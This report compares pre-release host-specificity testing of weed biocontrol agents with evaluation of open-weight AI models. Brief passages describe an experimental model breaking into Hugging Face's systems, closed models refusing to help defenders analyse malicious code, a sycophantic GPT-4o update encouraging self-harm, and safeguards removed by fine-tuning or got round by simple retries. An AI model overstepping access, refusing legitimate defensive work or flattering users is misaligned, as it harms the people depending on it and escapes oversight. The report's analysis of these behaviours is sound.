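# What pre-release screening of biocontrol organisms teaches open-weight model evaluation

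## What it means that a release cannot be recalled

Classical biological control suppresses an invasive weed or pest by introducing one of its natural enemies from the region it came from. Many invasive plants reach a new country without the insects and diseases that attacked them at home, and iBiocontrol, a North American information site on the method, gives this as one reason they thrive. Practitioners look for an insect, mite or fungus that attacks the weed, test whether it would also attack other plants, and release it. They call the released organism the agent and the plant it is meant to suppress the target weed. In the definition that McFadyen (1998) uses in *Biological Control of Weeds*, the method is "classical" because practitioners expect the agent to establish itself and need no further releases. Since the mid-1800s, practitioners have released more than 540 agents against 230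 weed species in 97 countries.

AI developers take a comparable step when they publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Weed specialists have been making irreversible releases for more than 150 years, some of them bad mistakes, while AI developers have been doing so for only a few years. The lessons for model testing in this report are inferences from two separate literatures, so each parallel needs its own argument.

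### From survey to release

Dalmatian toadflax is a European plant that by the 1990s was crowding out native species in parts of western North America. To control a weed like this with its natural enemies, researchers first identify the plant and where it came from, which is harder than it sounds. They may compare DNA to find the region whose strain matches the invader, because some enemies, especially fungi, attack only one strain. Then they survey the plant in its native range, search the literature for specialised enemies, and pick candidates that seem likely to damage the weed but few other plants.

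To test host specificity, testers confine the candidates, offer a series of plant species to the adults and any mobile larvae, and record what they eat. If the larvae cannot walk between plants, the testers watch where the females lay their eggs. Eggs themselves do little damage, so the most important question is whether the young can feed and develop on the plant. McFadyen treats a refusal as conclusive if the insects are healthy, ready to feed and from the same population as those due for release. Acceptance is harder to interpret, since a caged insect may eat a plant that it would never attack in the wild. This work took about three scientist-years for each agent tested and introduced, and cost about $460,000 in 1997, including technical support and facilities.

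Practitioners released a beetle, *Mecinus janthiniformis*, against the toadflax in the 1990s, and within twenty years it was controlling most of the weed's infestations in western North America. At one site that iBiocontrol describes, the beetle arrived in 2009, and by 2014 the toadflax had fallen below the density at which it does economic or ecological harm. Results this good are uncommon. Some toadflax remains, as the programme intended. Fewer weeds support fewer insects, and in many such systems the two populations fluctuate until both settle at a low level.

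That equilibrium also makes an agent hard to recall. To get rid of the beetle, a land agency would have to find every surviving colony or kill every toadflax plant that could feed one, and the programme exists because people could not kill all the toadflax. Spraying insecticide over the whole range would kill many other insects. iBiocontrol lists "self dispersing, even into difficult terrain" as an advantage of the method and "irreversible" as a disadvantage, though both describe much the same property.

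A biocontrol release becomes irreversible once the agent establishes, which usually takes one to three years. Some agents never establish. Practitioners can stop making further releases, and their code of practice tells them to do so when an agent proves ineffective, but stopping has no effect on the insects already released.

Discussions of irreversible releases tend to cite the notorious cases of the cane toad in Australia and the mongoose in the Caribbean. iBiocontrol does not count either as true classical biological control, which it says relies on rigorous testing of highly specialised agents. That is a fair description of present practice but less fair to the history, because early weed programmes also released insects with little or no testing.

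### Three eras of testing

The oldest release on record happened by mistake in 1795, when people brought a scale insect to India thinking it was a close relative used to make dye. From 1863, people spread it deliberately to control invasive prickly pears. *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, a global review of weed agents by Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019), divides the period that followed into three eras.

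Until 1960, testers either skipped host-specificity testing or concentrated on showing that the agent would not attack crops. From the 1940s, the continental United States regulated agents under a 1912 plant quarantine act that also focused on economically important crops. Between 1961 and 1990, testers increasingly tried plants closely related to the target weed to find out what the agent could live on. But they mostly chose relatives from the weed's area of origin, so they could miss plants that the agent would meet after release. Since about 1990, test lists have included more and more species native to the receiving country. Hinz and colleagues attribute this to changing social and economic values, which coincided with new environmental legislation, and add that molecular methods made it much clearer which native plants were related to the weed.

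These eras overlap. The US Endangered Species Act extended protection to native plants in 1973, well before testing practice caught up. McFadyen describes the overall shift as a change in the question testers asked. Early testers wanted to show that a given list of valued plants was safe, while later ones wanted to know the agent's whole potential host range and work out from that which plants were at risk.

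This history matters more than it would in pesticide regulation, where an authority can withdraw a product that fails a newer standard. An insect that passed a crop test in 1955 may still be feeding today, in a country that has since come to care about its native thistles. The test may have been sound for what people wanted to know at the time. The share of agents that attack the wrong plants did fall from era to era, but nobody could recall the earlier ones. A published model can't be recalled either, and it will outlast whatever list of misuses its evaluators had in mind when it was released.

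### What a developer gives up

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a company that publishes such models. People often loosely call these models "open source". The standard definition of open source AI requires a data recipe, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included one. The missing recipe makes little difference to the risk, because the weights alone are enough to run and change the model.

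People usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data or a new task. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical records. Fine-tuning can also stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already produced thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

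A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the ability to withdraw a faulty version from everyone using it, as two OpenAI releases from 2025 show. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could restore the previous version for everyone, and did, because people used GPT-4o through servers it controlled. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b that year. Casper and colleagues, who contrast the two releases, report that gpt-oss-120b was downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If it had turned out to have the same fault, OpenAI could have taken down its download page and offered a corrected version, but the copies people had already downloaded would have kept working as before.

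Besides the ability to recall the model, the developer loses its view of what people do with it. A company that hosts its own model can look for patterns of abuse in the traffic, but it receives no traffic from copies running on private machines. Updates also become voluntary. Tse and colleagues point out that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user, whereas a fix to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers adopt it. Finally, access becomes permanent, because the developer cannot take downloaded weights away from someone who uses them to write malware, as a host could by closing that customer's account.

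The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes these losses as permanent. A model trained to refuse certain requests can still refuse them after publication, but this protection can be weak. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro declined some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

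When a release cannot be recalled, users gain some of the control that the developer loses. AISI lists as a benefit of open-weight models that they are a stable base no provider can alter or discontinue. Hugging Face had reason to value that independence in the summer of 2026, after an experimental OpenAI model broke into its systems. Hall reported in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead. In biological control, the persistence that makes a release hard to undo also benefits users. A rancher pays little for the toadflax beetle in its twentieth year because the beetle population sustains itself.

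A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterward. Likewise, an insect in quarantine can still be released next year, but it cannot be recalled once it has established outside. Waiting keeps both options available, though it has drawbacks.

### Who publishes the leading models, and how far they trail

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi series, Z.AI makes GLM, and DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish widely used families. Hall cites a Mozilla count in which seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight. In early December the overall leader was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had put on Hugging Face a month before (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The best American open-weight model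 was Amazon's Ergo, released only days earlier.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better model; Kimi's was 64 days when its weights were released. Closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the true lag is longer.

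The gap can shrink to almost nothing on a different index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported in October that the model scored 55 on another index from the same testing firm, behind only one closed competitor, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

The lag looks longer for hacking, and its trend is hard to make out. AISI gave 70 short hacking tasks to GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model it had tested by July 2026, and found it level with closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lag seemed to be shrinking.

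Later results are less clear. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running series of estimates, put the cyber gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. Two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April, and AISI had warned that its own figure did not predict whether open models would repeat them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then placed Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, significantly below the newest closed models. That might mean the gap has widened again, or it might mean very little, since Epoch AI and AISI use different tests and their ranges overlap. Findings also differ on whether open models are further behind on cyber than in general. Epoch AI finds that they are, while CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about six months behind overall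 and only four on cyber.

A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that open-weight models lag closed ones by two to seven months. The surveys that Casper and colleagues relied on had put the lag at six to twelve months. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights is therefore usually dealing with capabilities that closed models have already offered, under supervision, for a few months. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to strengthen their systems before the same capabilities circulate without the safeguards.

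### Persistence, spread and lasting harm

"Irreversible" can mean that the released thing persists, that it spreads, or that nobody can repair the harm it does. One can be true without the others, and they apply differently to insects and to model weights.

A biocontrol agent persists as long as it has food. Hinz and colleagues use this to distinguish two kinds of non-target attack, which is field damage to plants other than the target weed. In spillover, agents that have become numerous on the weed also feed on related plants nearby, and this feeding declines as the weed does. In sustained attack, the agent can complete its development on the other plant and maintain a population there without the weed. A programme that controls the weed may therefore end spillover without stopping sustained attack.

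Model weights last indefinitely without upkeep, though running a large model takes a good deal of hardware. The risk added by an old model shrinks once better ones are freely available, because hardly anyone, well-meaning or otherwise, then has much reason to use it. Persistence therefore matters less for a model than for an established insect, which no successor makes obsolete.

Model weights can spread faster than biocontrol agents, although they spread only when people copy them. Agents can spread on their own or as accidental cargo, and 67 of the 457 species that Hinz and colleagues traced reached additional countries in these ways. But a beetle may need many generations to cross a mountain range, and ecologists can track its spread during those years. Copying weights costs almost nothing, and neither distance nor climate slows it down. Most of the world could download Kimi K3.1 Pro on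 the day Moonshot uploaded it.

Only some of the harm from a release is reversible. Chewed leaves grow back. Hinz and colleagues found that spillover had injured individual plants, but they found no recorded case in which it had reduced a whole population of a non-target species. They concede that few studies have looked for such an effect. Sustained attack is more likely to cause a population decline, which could end in extinction if the plant were rare enough.

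Some harms from a released model can be remedied even though the model remains available. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. Once users install a fix, the attack based on it stops working, but the fix does not undo any earlier theft. Other harms have no such fix. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

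Recall would not have repaired such harms either. When OpenAI withdrew the faulty GPT-4o, it stopped further exposure but did not help anyone the model had already encouraged towards self-harm, so closed models can also do irreparable damage. A release that nobody can recall may do no such damage. The toadflax beetle is as hard to remove as any agent that attacked a native plant, so the permanence of a release is not evidence that it was a mistake. Permanence does mean that a mistake keeps causing harm after everyone has recognised it.

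## How often released organisms have harmed the wrong species

Weed specialists have catalogued their releases of biocontrol agents since 1982, more than a century after the first deliberate release. Hinz and colleagues made the first worldwide count of how often these agents had attacked the wrong plants. They started with the 2014 edition of the field's register, *Biological Control of Weeds: A World Catalogue*, and added cases from ten earlier reviews, from theses and unpublished reports, and from correspondence with researchers.

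Hinz and colleagues stopped their count at 2008, although the catalogue ran to the start of 2013. The latest release known to have caused an attack was in 2008, and they assumed that newer agents had not had time to cause one, or that nobody had published it yet. The cut-off makes little difference to the totals. EPPO, the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization, counts 468 agents released by 2012, only 11 more than Hinz and colleagues.

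They defined non-target attack as any field damage to a native plant or to a useful one, such as a crop, an ornamental or a timber tree. They left out damage seen only in laboratories or experimental plots, and attacks confined to invasive foreign relatives of the target weed. They also left out indirect harm, such as an agent competing with native insects for food, because researchers have documented few examples in weed control. The definition sets no minimum amount of damage, so the totals include a lot of feeding that did the plants no lasting harm.

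### The totals and the trend

Of the 457 agents released by 2008, 60 (13.1%) attacked at least one non-target plant, and 42 of those 60 attacked native plants. Practitioners often release the same agent in several countries or against several weeds. When Hinz and colleagues counted each of these releases separately, they found that 122 of 1,517 (8.0%) led to non-target attack.

Many of those releases could not have harmed anything, because the agent never established. The catalogue grades the abundance of established agents, and Hinz and colleagues had grades for 652 releases, about 13% of which led to non-target attack. People probably watched these releases most closely, so 13% may be too high for established agents in general, but 8% is certainly too low.

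Serious harm is much rarer. On current evidence, only two of the 457 agents (0.4%), both weevils that feed on thistle seeds, could reduce whole populations of a native plant where practitioners released them. A third agent, a cactus moth, spread from the Caribbean to Florida, where it threatens rare cacti.

Of the agents first released up to 1960, 18.2% attacked non-target species, compared with 9.9% of those released between 1991 and 2008. This drop might be due to chance. Hinz and colleagues report a P value of 0.061, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time if the true rate had not changed. Their test statistic gives that P value with one degree of freedom, but they report two, which would make it about 0.17.

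The fall per release, from 14.8% to 5.3%, is much harder to explain by chance (P < 0.001). But releases of the same agent are not independent, since one agent sent to ten countries can count as ten bad releases or ten good ones. This makes the result weaker evidence than 1,517 separate trials would be. The most encouraging change is in sustained attack, which continues without the weed. The share of agents causing it fell from 12% before 1960 to 1% in 1991–2008 (P = 0.021), and only two agents released after 1990 have caused it.

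Better tests may explain the decline, but so may stricter regulators, as Hinz and colleagues acknowledge. An authority that rejects every doubtful insect will approve fewer harmful ones even if the tests haven't improved. Observers have also had less time to notice recent agents attacking the wrong plants. At the time of the review, almost seventy years had passed since a 1950 release, but only fourteen since a 2005 release.

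The newest figure has the same problem. Undark's *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?* (2025) cites a 2020 paper in which Hinz and co-authors put the share at about 5% for agents released between 2009 and 2016. Some of those agents had been in the field for only about four years by then.

The rate of harm can also appear to fall because the denominator has changed. An earlier count for Hawaii, the continental United States and the Caribbean found that 15 of the 117 agents that had established (12.8%) attacked native plants. Hinz and colleagues repeated the count with newer data but included every agent released, even those that failed to establish and so had no chance to attack native plants. They got 20 of 211 (9.5%) and suggested that testing might have improved.

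### Whether testers could have known

Some releases caused more than one kind of attack, so Hinz and colleagues counted 132 cases among the 122 releases. They classed 43 as sustained attack, 58 as spillover and 19 as collateral damage. The other 12 were unclear. In collateral damage, agents run out of the weed and then feed for a few days or weeks on unrelated plants nearby, on which they cannot develop.

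They then judged whether the information available before release should have led people to expect each case, and classed 70 as predictable and 62 as not. In 58 of those 62, nobody had tested the plant. In the other four, testers had tested the plant and judged it not at risk, so these were false negatives. None of the four caused significant harm to the plants, and their causes ranged from test design to the release of insects from an untested population.

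Hinz and colleagues conclude that a better choice of test plants could have avoided more than 90% of the unpredicted attacks. That figure seems too high. They assume that tests on the 58 missing plants would have given the right answer. They also count most of the collateral damage as avoidable, though they describe such damage as typically unpredictable because it falls on plants that testers have little reason to try.

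The change over time is better evidence that test lists improved. Among releases from 1961 to 1990, 54% of attacks were on plants that nobody had tested, compared with 16% among releases from 1991 to 2008. The share of attacks that were predicted rose from 33% to 70%, so the people who approved the later releases could have expected most of the attacks that followed.

Some of the 70 predictable cases involved serious misjudgements. In 21 of them, people had underestimated the extent of the attack, and 19 of those 21 involved three weevils released against thistles in North America. Testers had exposed a few native thistles to one of these weevils and to a fly released against the same group of weeds, and the results suggested that attack was unlikely. Hinz and colleagues still treat such attacks as predictable because surveys in Europe had already found the insects on several genera of thistle.

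That is reasonable if the question is whether anyone could have known. But some of these cases might count as false negatives if we ask whether the test gave the right answer, depending on which thistles the testers had tried. With only four on the list, a few more would change the figure a lot.

Missing records also bias the count of false negatives downward. When Hinz and colleagues could not find out whether a plant had been tested, they inferred it from tests of other agents for the same weed. If they could not do that either, they assumed the plant was untested. An attack on an untested plant cannot be a false negative, so this assumption can only lower the count.

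### Four false negatives out of what?

Hinz and colleagues report that the four false negatives make up less than 1% of all releases. These four cases make up a much larger share of the attacks.

| Denominator | Four as a share | Why it is not a test's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,517 releases | 0.3% | Includes releases without any testing and agents that never established |
| 132 cases of attack | 3.0% | Includes predictable attacks and attacks on untested plants |
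| 62 unpredicted cases | 6.5% | Consists almost entirely of attacks on untested plants |

Measuring how often testers are wrong when they clear a plant requires a different denominator, the number of agent-plant pairings that testers cleared and somebody later checked in the field. Nobody has counted these pairings or checked most of the plants. If testers had cleared 100 agents on 40 plants each, and observers had checked them all, four errors in 4,000 would be 0.1%, which is better than any figure in the table.

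A regulator might also ask what share of the real dangers the tests miss. Calculating that requires knowing how many dangers the tests catch. Release records omit most of these, because an insect that fails badly in quarantine is usually not released. False alarms are hard to count for the same reason. If testers reject an insect for eating a plant that it would have ignored in the wild, it is never released, and nobody can observe the mistake.

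Some false alarms come to light when regulators approve an agent despite a worrying test result. Barton (2004), in *How good are we at predicting the field host-range of fungal pathogens*, compared predictions with field records for 26 fungi released against weeds. She found no report of an unexpected attack, and several fungi that had infected other plants in tests were not recorded on them in the field. This comparison comes closer to measuring the tests' accuracy than the four false negatives can, though it too depends on someone having looked for attacks on other plants.

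Later papers restated the "less than 1%" figure as a claim about accuracy. *Editorial overview* (Müller-Schärer and Schaffner, 2020) called predictions of non-target attack "more than 99% accurate". *Fighting neobiota with neobiota* (Sun, Müller-Schärer and Schaffner, 2022) repeated this and applied it to 313 established agents. In the editorial, however, 313 is the number of agents whose effect on the target weed could be assessed, in a separate finding.

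Even without the mix-up, 99% would be a poor measure of how well the tests work. Someone who ran no tests and called every release harmless would have been correct for 1,395 of the 1,517, or 92%.

### Attacks that nobody recorded

All these figures depend on somebody noticing the damage and reporting it. Hinz and colleagues say that records too often come from chance observations and that their totals may be underestimates. Researchers have looked systematically in New Zealand, where Landcare Research's *New Insights into Predicting Non-Target Impacts* gives a rate of 8 in 33 agents (24%), nearly twice the world figure. It attributes the difference mainly to greater search effort. The damage found there was minor.

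Few countries make that effort. Sun and colleagues say quantitative monitoring is sporadic because most of the money goes into finding and screening new agents. *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents* reviewed 1,099 insects and other arthropods evaluated for pest control in Latin America and the Caribbean and found hardly any mention of harm to other species. A lack of follow-up studies may be part of the reason.

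Hinz and her co-authors work in biological control themselves, and they open their review by saying that approval for new agents is getting harder to obtain, so they have an interest in a reassuring answer. But they also had access to unpublished reports and personal contacts that an outsider might not have found, and they published the details of their cases, so a sceptic can reclassify them.

The sharpest criticism of the field's safety claims, *Risks and Rewards* (Havens, Jolls and colleagues, 2019), came out a month after the review and did not discuss that review. Havens, Jolls and colleagues re-examined the studies behind two older meta-analyses, one of which had concluded that harm to non-target plants was rare and minimal. They found that most of the studies lacked the data or the design to measure an agent's effect on any plant, target or non-target.

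The Chicago Botanic Garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?* reports that fewer than 3% of more than 425 papers were both designed well enough to detect a decline in the weed and found a measurable effect. That figure is about effectiveness against the weed, but a study that could not detect a decline in the weed would probably also miss a smaller decline in a native plant.

Hinz, Bourchier and colleagues (2019), in *Comment on Havens and colleagues (2019)*, replied that the critics' examples of harm all came from early programmes. They also objected that the critics had excluded field studies without control sites, some of which had followed weeds over large areas for more than ten years. The second objection is fair. But they rely on the 2019 review as evidence that modern practice is safe, and that review depends on the same patchy observation that the critics complain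 about. Both groups want more monitoring.

Serious harm from tested agents seems to have been uncommon, and sustained attack seems to have become rarer. The percentages are best read as minimum estimates of how often agents feed on the wrong plants.

### What a comparable record for open-weight models would need

No equivalent of the 13% seems to exist for open-weight models. Calculating one would first require a list of releases and a rule for what counts as a release. Each entry in the weed catalogue is the first release of one agent against one weed in one country, with a few exceptions for repeat attempts. The entry records whether the agent became established, how abundant it became and how much it affected the weed, and the permitted answers include "unknown" and "too early".

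Models are harder to count. A developer may publish one model in several sizes, and other people then fine-tune, merge or compress it into thousands of derivatives. Counting every derivative as a release would make the rate of harm look tiny, while counting only the originals would mean that a single malicious derivative put the whole family on the list of harmful releases. Either rule could work, provided that the cataloguers chose it before they knew what rate of harm it would produce.

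The record would also need predictions that developers wrote down before release. These would have to include which harms evaluators tested for, whether they tried fine-tuning the model to bring those harms out, and what they expected to happen, because nobody can later score a statement that the risk is "acceptable". A list of what evaluators did not test would be just as useful, since 58 of the 62 unpredicted attacks were on untested plants. To find out what share of dangerous models the evaluations catch, the cataloguers would need to know about models that developers held back because of a bad result.

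The hardest part would be connecting an observed harm to a release. An entomologist can usually identify a beetle on a leaf, but a fraudulent email doesn't show which model wrote it. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, across several jurisdictions, which makes it hard to decide who is accountable. They call for research on provenance and forensics to trace a model's origin and use. Hinz and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when an agent released against four weeds in one country attacked another plant. They counted all four releases because they could not tell which was responsible.

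Parts of such a record existed in 2026. Hugging Face hosts many of the models and publishes download counts, though these do not measure how many people run a model or what they do with it. Some developers publish safety evaluations, and government institutes such as AISI test some models after release. Public databases of AI incidents collect reports of harm, mostly from the press. Casper and colleagues mention better incident reporting among the measures others have proposed. Nobody appears to have combined these sources into a catalogue that lists each release with the predictions made for it and the harms that followed.

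A cataloguer who started late could still fill some of the gaps. Stored weights do not change, so in 2035 she could test a 2026 model for a danger nobody had thought of at its release. But she could not reconstruct what the developer had expected unless the developer had written it down at the time.

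## Choosing which species and which capabilities to test

Nearly all the unpredicted attacks were on plants that testers had not included, so much of the protection from screening depends on which plants they choose to test.

Biocontrol screeners need a list of test species because they cannot test every plant. The thistle and knapweed tribe, a group of related genera within a plant family, has about 2,400 species. Cripps, Jackman and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of Specialization of Cassida rubiginosa on Cirsium arvense (Compositae, Cardueae)*, tested one leaf-feeding beetle on 16 of them, using 80 potted plants and 960 newly hatched larvae over about ten weeks. Testing the whole tribe this way would take about 12,000 pots and 144,000 larvae, and plants outside the tribe would still be untested.

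Early testers, who worried mainly about crops, shut a candidate insect in with a crop plant to see whether it would eat or starve. Harris and Zwölfer (1968), in *Screening of Phytophagous Insects for Biological Control of Weeds*, called this "starvation test" inadequate. They wanted testers to work out the insect's host range first, from its biology, the plants that related insects eat and the cues by which it recognises food, and then use crops to confirm the limits of that range. Even if a test shows that wheat is safe, it gives little reason to think that a native thistle is safe too.

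### Working outwards from the weed

In 1974 A. J. Wapshere proposed the centrifugal phylogenetic method, which most programmes have followed since. "Phylogenetic" refers to evolutionary relationships and "centrifugal" to testing outwards from the weed. Testers start with other species in the weed's genus, then move to other genera in its tribe, other tribes in its family, and finally other families. Wapshere also included "safeguard" species, unrelated plants that people particularly want to protect or have a special reason to suspect might be attacked.

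Suppose a Eurasian thistle called greyspine has invaded the northern Great Plains, and testers have found a leaf beetle that eats it in its native range. Greyspine belongs to *Cirsium*, a genus with many native species in North America. Greyspine is invented, but the relatives in this short test list are real.

| Step | Plants to test | Why these |
|---|---|---|
| Same genus | Wavyleaf, Flodman's, Platte, field and Pitcher's thistles | North American natives; Pitcher's thistle is federally threatened |
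| Same tribe, other genera | Globe artichoke, safflower | Crops |
| Same family, other tribes | Sunflower, lettuce | Crops; sunflower also grows wild on the plains |
| Other families (safeguards) | Wheat, alfalfa | Valuable locally, but unrelated |

If the larvae die on all five native thistles and both crops in the tribe, the testers can use sunflower and lettuce as confirmation and then stop. If some larvae mature on artichoke, the beetle's range extends beyond *Cirsium*, and the testers should try more genera in the tribe before testing plants outside it. The iBiocontrol glossary entry for *centrifugal phylogenetic approach* describes widening the list "until specificity is established" but doesn't define "established". One workable reading is that testers stop once the agent has failed on every plant in the next full step beyond the one where it last succeeded.

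If an insect feeds or survives for a long time on one plant, testers may add others from the same genus to the test list. For example, Taylor and Dhileepan (2019), in *Implications of the changing phylogenetic relationships of Acacia s.l.*, report that testers added at least eight species to the approved lists for some moths considered for release in Australia.

The list of species to test depends on the country as well as the weed. New Zealand has no native plants in the thistle tribe. The beetle that Cripps and colleagues studied feeds on at least 21 species of the tribe in its native range, but New Zealand judged the possible damage to artichokes acceptable and released it. A beetle with that diet would fail at the first step if it were proposed for greyspine in North America.

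### Does the risk fall with distance?

Smith, Beck and Gaskin (2011) pointed out that agents respond to the chemical and physical characteristics of plants rather than to their ancestry, and that relatedness is a stand-in for those characteristics. The method assumes that close relatives have inherited similar characteristics, so an agent that rejects the weed's nearest relatives will probably reject its distant ones too.

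The field record supports this fairly well. Of the 132 cases of non-target attack that Hinz and colleagues compiled, 45% were on plants in the target weed's genus and 76% were on plants in its family. Even the largest plant families contain only about a tenth of flowering plant species, so 76% is far more than chance would produce. People may look harder for damage on the weed's relatives, but that bias would have to be enormous to explain the difference.

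The other 32 cases don't weaken the assumption much. Thirteen came from five insects with broad diets that people released against the shrub lantana between 1902 and 1960, with little or no testing. Hinz and colleagues class the remaining 19 as collateral damage. They use that term only for feeding on unrelated plants, so it partly restates the problem, but such damage is at least short-lived.

The share of attacks within the weed's family rose from 50% before 1960 to 85% in 1991–2008, as one would expect if testers had stopped approving insects with broad diets. The remaining danger is therefore concentrated among the weed's near relatives, so a test list should have the most entries there.

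Cripps and colleagues measured the decline directly. They put 12 larvae on each plant and counted how many reached adulthood. Their fitted curve is

survival (%) = 100 / (1 + exp(−1.206 + 0.0321 × d)),

where *d* is the evolutionary distance from the beetle's main host in millions of years, counted along both branches back to the common ancestor. Survival is 77% at zero distance, 50% at 38 million years and 20% at 80 million. Distance explained 58.4% of the variation, and adding a measure of how thin the leaves were raised this to 66.7%. So the beetle's range has no sharp edge, and about a third of the variation remains unexplained. Two thistles of the genus *Carduus* gave different results. Larvae survived about as well on one as on the main host, but significantly less well on the other.

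Differences like this make it risky to let one species represent a whole branch. In *Phylogeny of Cirsium spp. in North America*, Slotta, Horvath and Foley (2012) built a family tree of 59 thistles and related plants and marked which ones various biocontrol agents attacked. A rust fungus attacked only one genus, but the insects' hosts were scattered across the branches. They concluded that testers may need several species from each branch. The tree was poorly resolved among the native North American thistles, so some of the scatter may be an artifact of the tree. The insects were still attacking thistles, so relatedness seems to be a good guide to the group at risk but a much worse guide to which of its members an agent will attack.

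Occasionally, a plant's relatedness to the weed is a poor guide to whether an insect can develop on it. Researchers considered a European weevil for use against hoary cress, a weed in the mustard family. The weevil could develop on two distantly related North American natives, but not on *Lepidium crenatum*, a native in the weed's own genus. *Feeding intensity of insect herbivores is associated more closely with key metabolite profiles* reports that, across 13 plant species, feeding was more closely associated with the plants' glucosinolates, the compounds that make mustard sharp, than with their ancestry. Host ranges with gaps like this are rare, according to the same paper, but a tester who had tried only *L. crenatum* from that genus might have stopped before testing the more distant relatives.

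Hinz and colleagues therefore recommend also testing plants that the agent's close insect relatives eat, and surveying what the agent eats in its native range. Australia released a sap-sucking bug against lantana, and the bug then attacked fiddlewood, a popular ornamental tree that nobody had tested. Later surveys in Mexico found the bug living on fiddlewood at low density. If testers had known this earlier, they would probably have tested fiddlewood.

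### When botanists redraw the family tree

Wapshere's method relied on the plant classifications of its day, which botanists had based largely on appearance. Briese (2005), in *Translating host-specificity test results into the real world*, argued for updating it with later research on how plants are related and how insects choose their hosts. In the revised version, testers measure each plant's distance from the weed on a family tree built from DNA. They leave out plants the agent would never meet because of climate or geography, and drop the unrelated safeguard species.

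Prickly acacia shows how much a revised evolutionary tree can change the choice of test species. When Australia began looking for agents against this weed in 1980, botanists placed it in *Acacia*, along with roughly a thousand Australian species. They have since split that genus into seven, and the weed now belongs to *Vachellia*, which has only nine native species in Australia. Its next closest relatives include some small shrubs called *Neptunia*. In the early 1980s, testers tried a seed-feeding beetle on 54 species. Twenty-four belonged to the pea subfamily, eight were unrelated to legumes, and only two would now be classed as *Vachellia*. Taylor and Dhileepan find the list lacking by modern standards but the testing adequate, since the beetle attacked neither of the two *Vachellia* species. They still suggest checking the pods of other *Vachellia* species that grow beside weeds infested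 with the beetle.

Taylor and Dhileepan's own proposed list has 46 species. It includes one naturalised *Vachellia* species but only four of the nine native ones, which are hard to obtain because they grow in remote places and nobody cultivates them. Two are *Neptunia*, on which some recently tested insects could live. Another 26 are still *Acacia*, although that genus is now about five steps from the weed on the evolutionary tree. Taylor and Dhileepan kept so many because regulators and the public want to be sure that acacias are safe. They think the extra species reassure people but add no information, and they cite Briese and a 2005 review by Sheppard, Heard and van Klinken for the complaint that regulators still follow the 1974 rules.

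The regulators have a point, though, because relatedness helps estimate how likely an attack is but not how bad it would be. Australians value their native acacias highly, and a small chance of harming a thousand species may deserve more testing than a larger chance of harming one.

The case for dropping distant safeguard species is stronger. *Phylogeny within the Anacardiaceae predicts host range of potential biological control agents* (Wheeler and Madeira, 2017) re-examines test results for 17 insects considered for use against Brazilian peppertree, a relative of mango, cashew and poison ivy. Three of the insects performed much worse on plants more distantly related to the weed, while the other 14 fed more generally across the family. Tests on the weed's relatives were therefore enough to identify the insects with broad diets, without tests on unrelated crops. The three were also the ones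 reviewers had recommended for release, but this is weaker support than it seems because reviewers had chosen them for their narrow diets.

A recent Florida test list for earleaf acacia (*Acacia auriculiformis*), an Australian tree invading the Everglades, uses the revised method. *Phylogenetics informs host range testing for Acacia auriculiformis in Florida* compares one gene across 126 DNA sequences, 98 of them new, and ranks plants by their genetic distance from the weed. The first list has 33 species: 15 from the weed's own group, nine from the next closest group and nine commercial legumes. A second list has another 30 in case regulators ask for them. An earlier list made with the older method missed five Florida natives closely related to the weed, probably because none is threatened or endangered.

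The ranking also needed human judgement. The researchers excluded one fairly close relative because it grows only in Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands, where an agent would have no earleaf acacia to live on. One bean appeared in the wrong part of the evolutionary tree, so they recommended collecting a new sample and sequencing it again. They had also chosen a slowly evolving gene, which gives steady distances but separates close relatives poorly.

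### How evaluators choose dangerous capabilities

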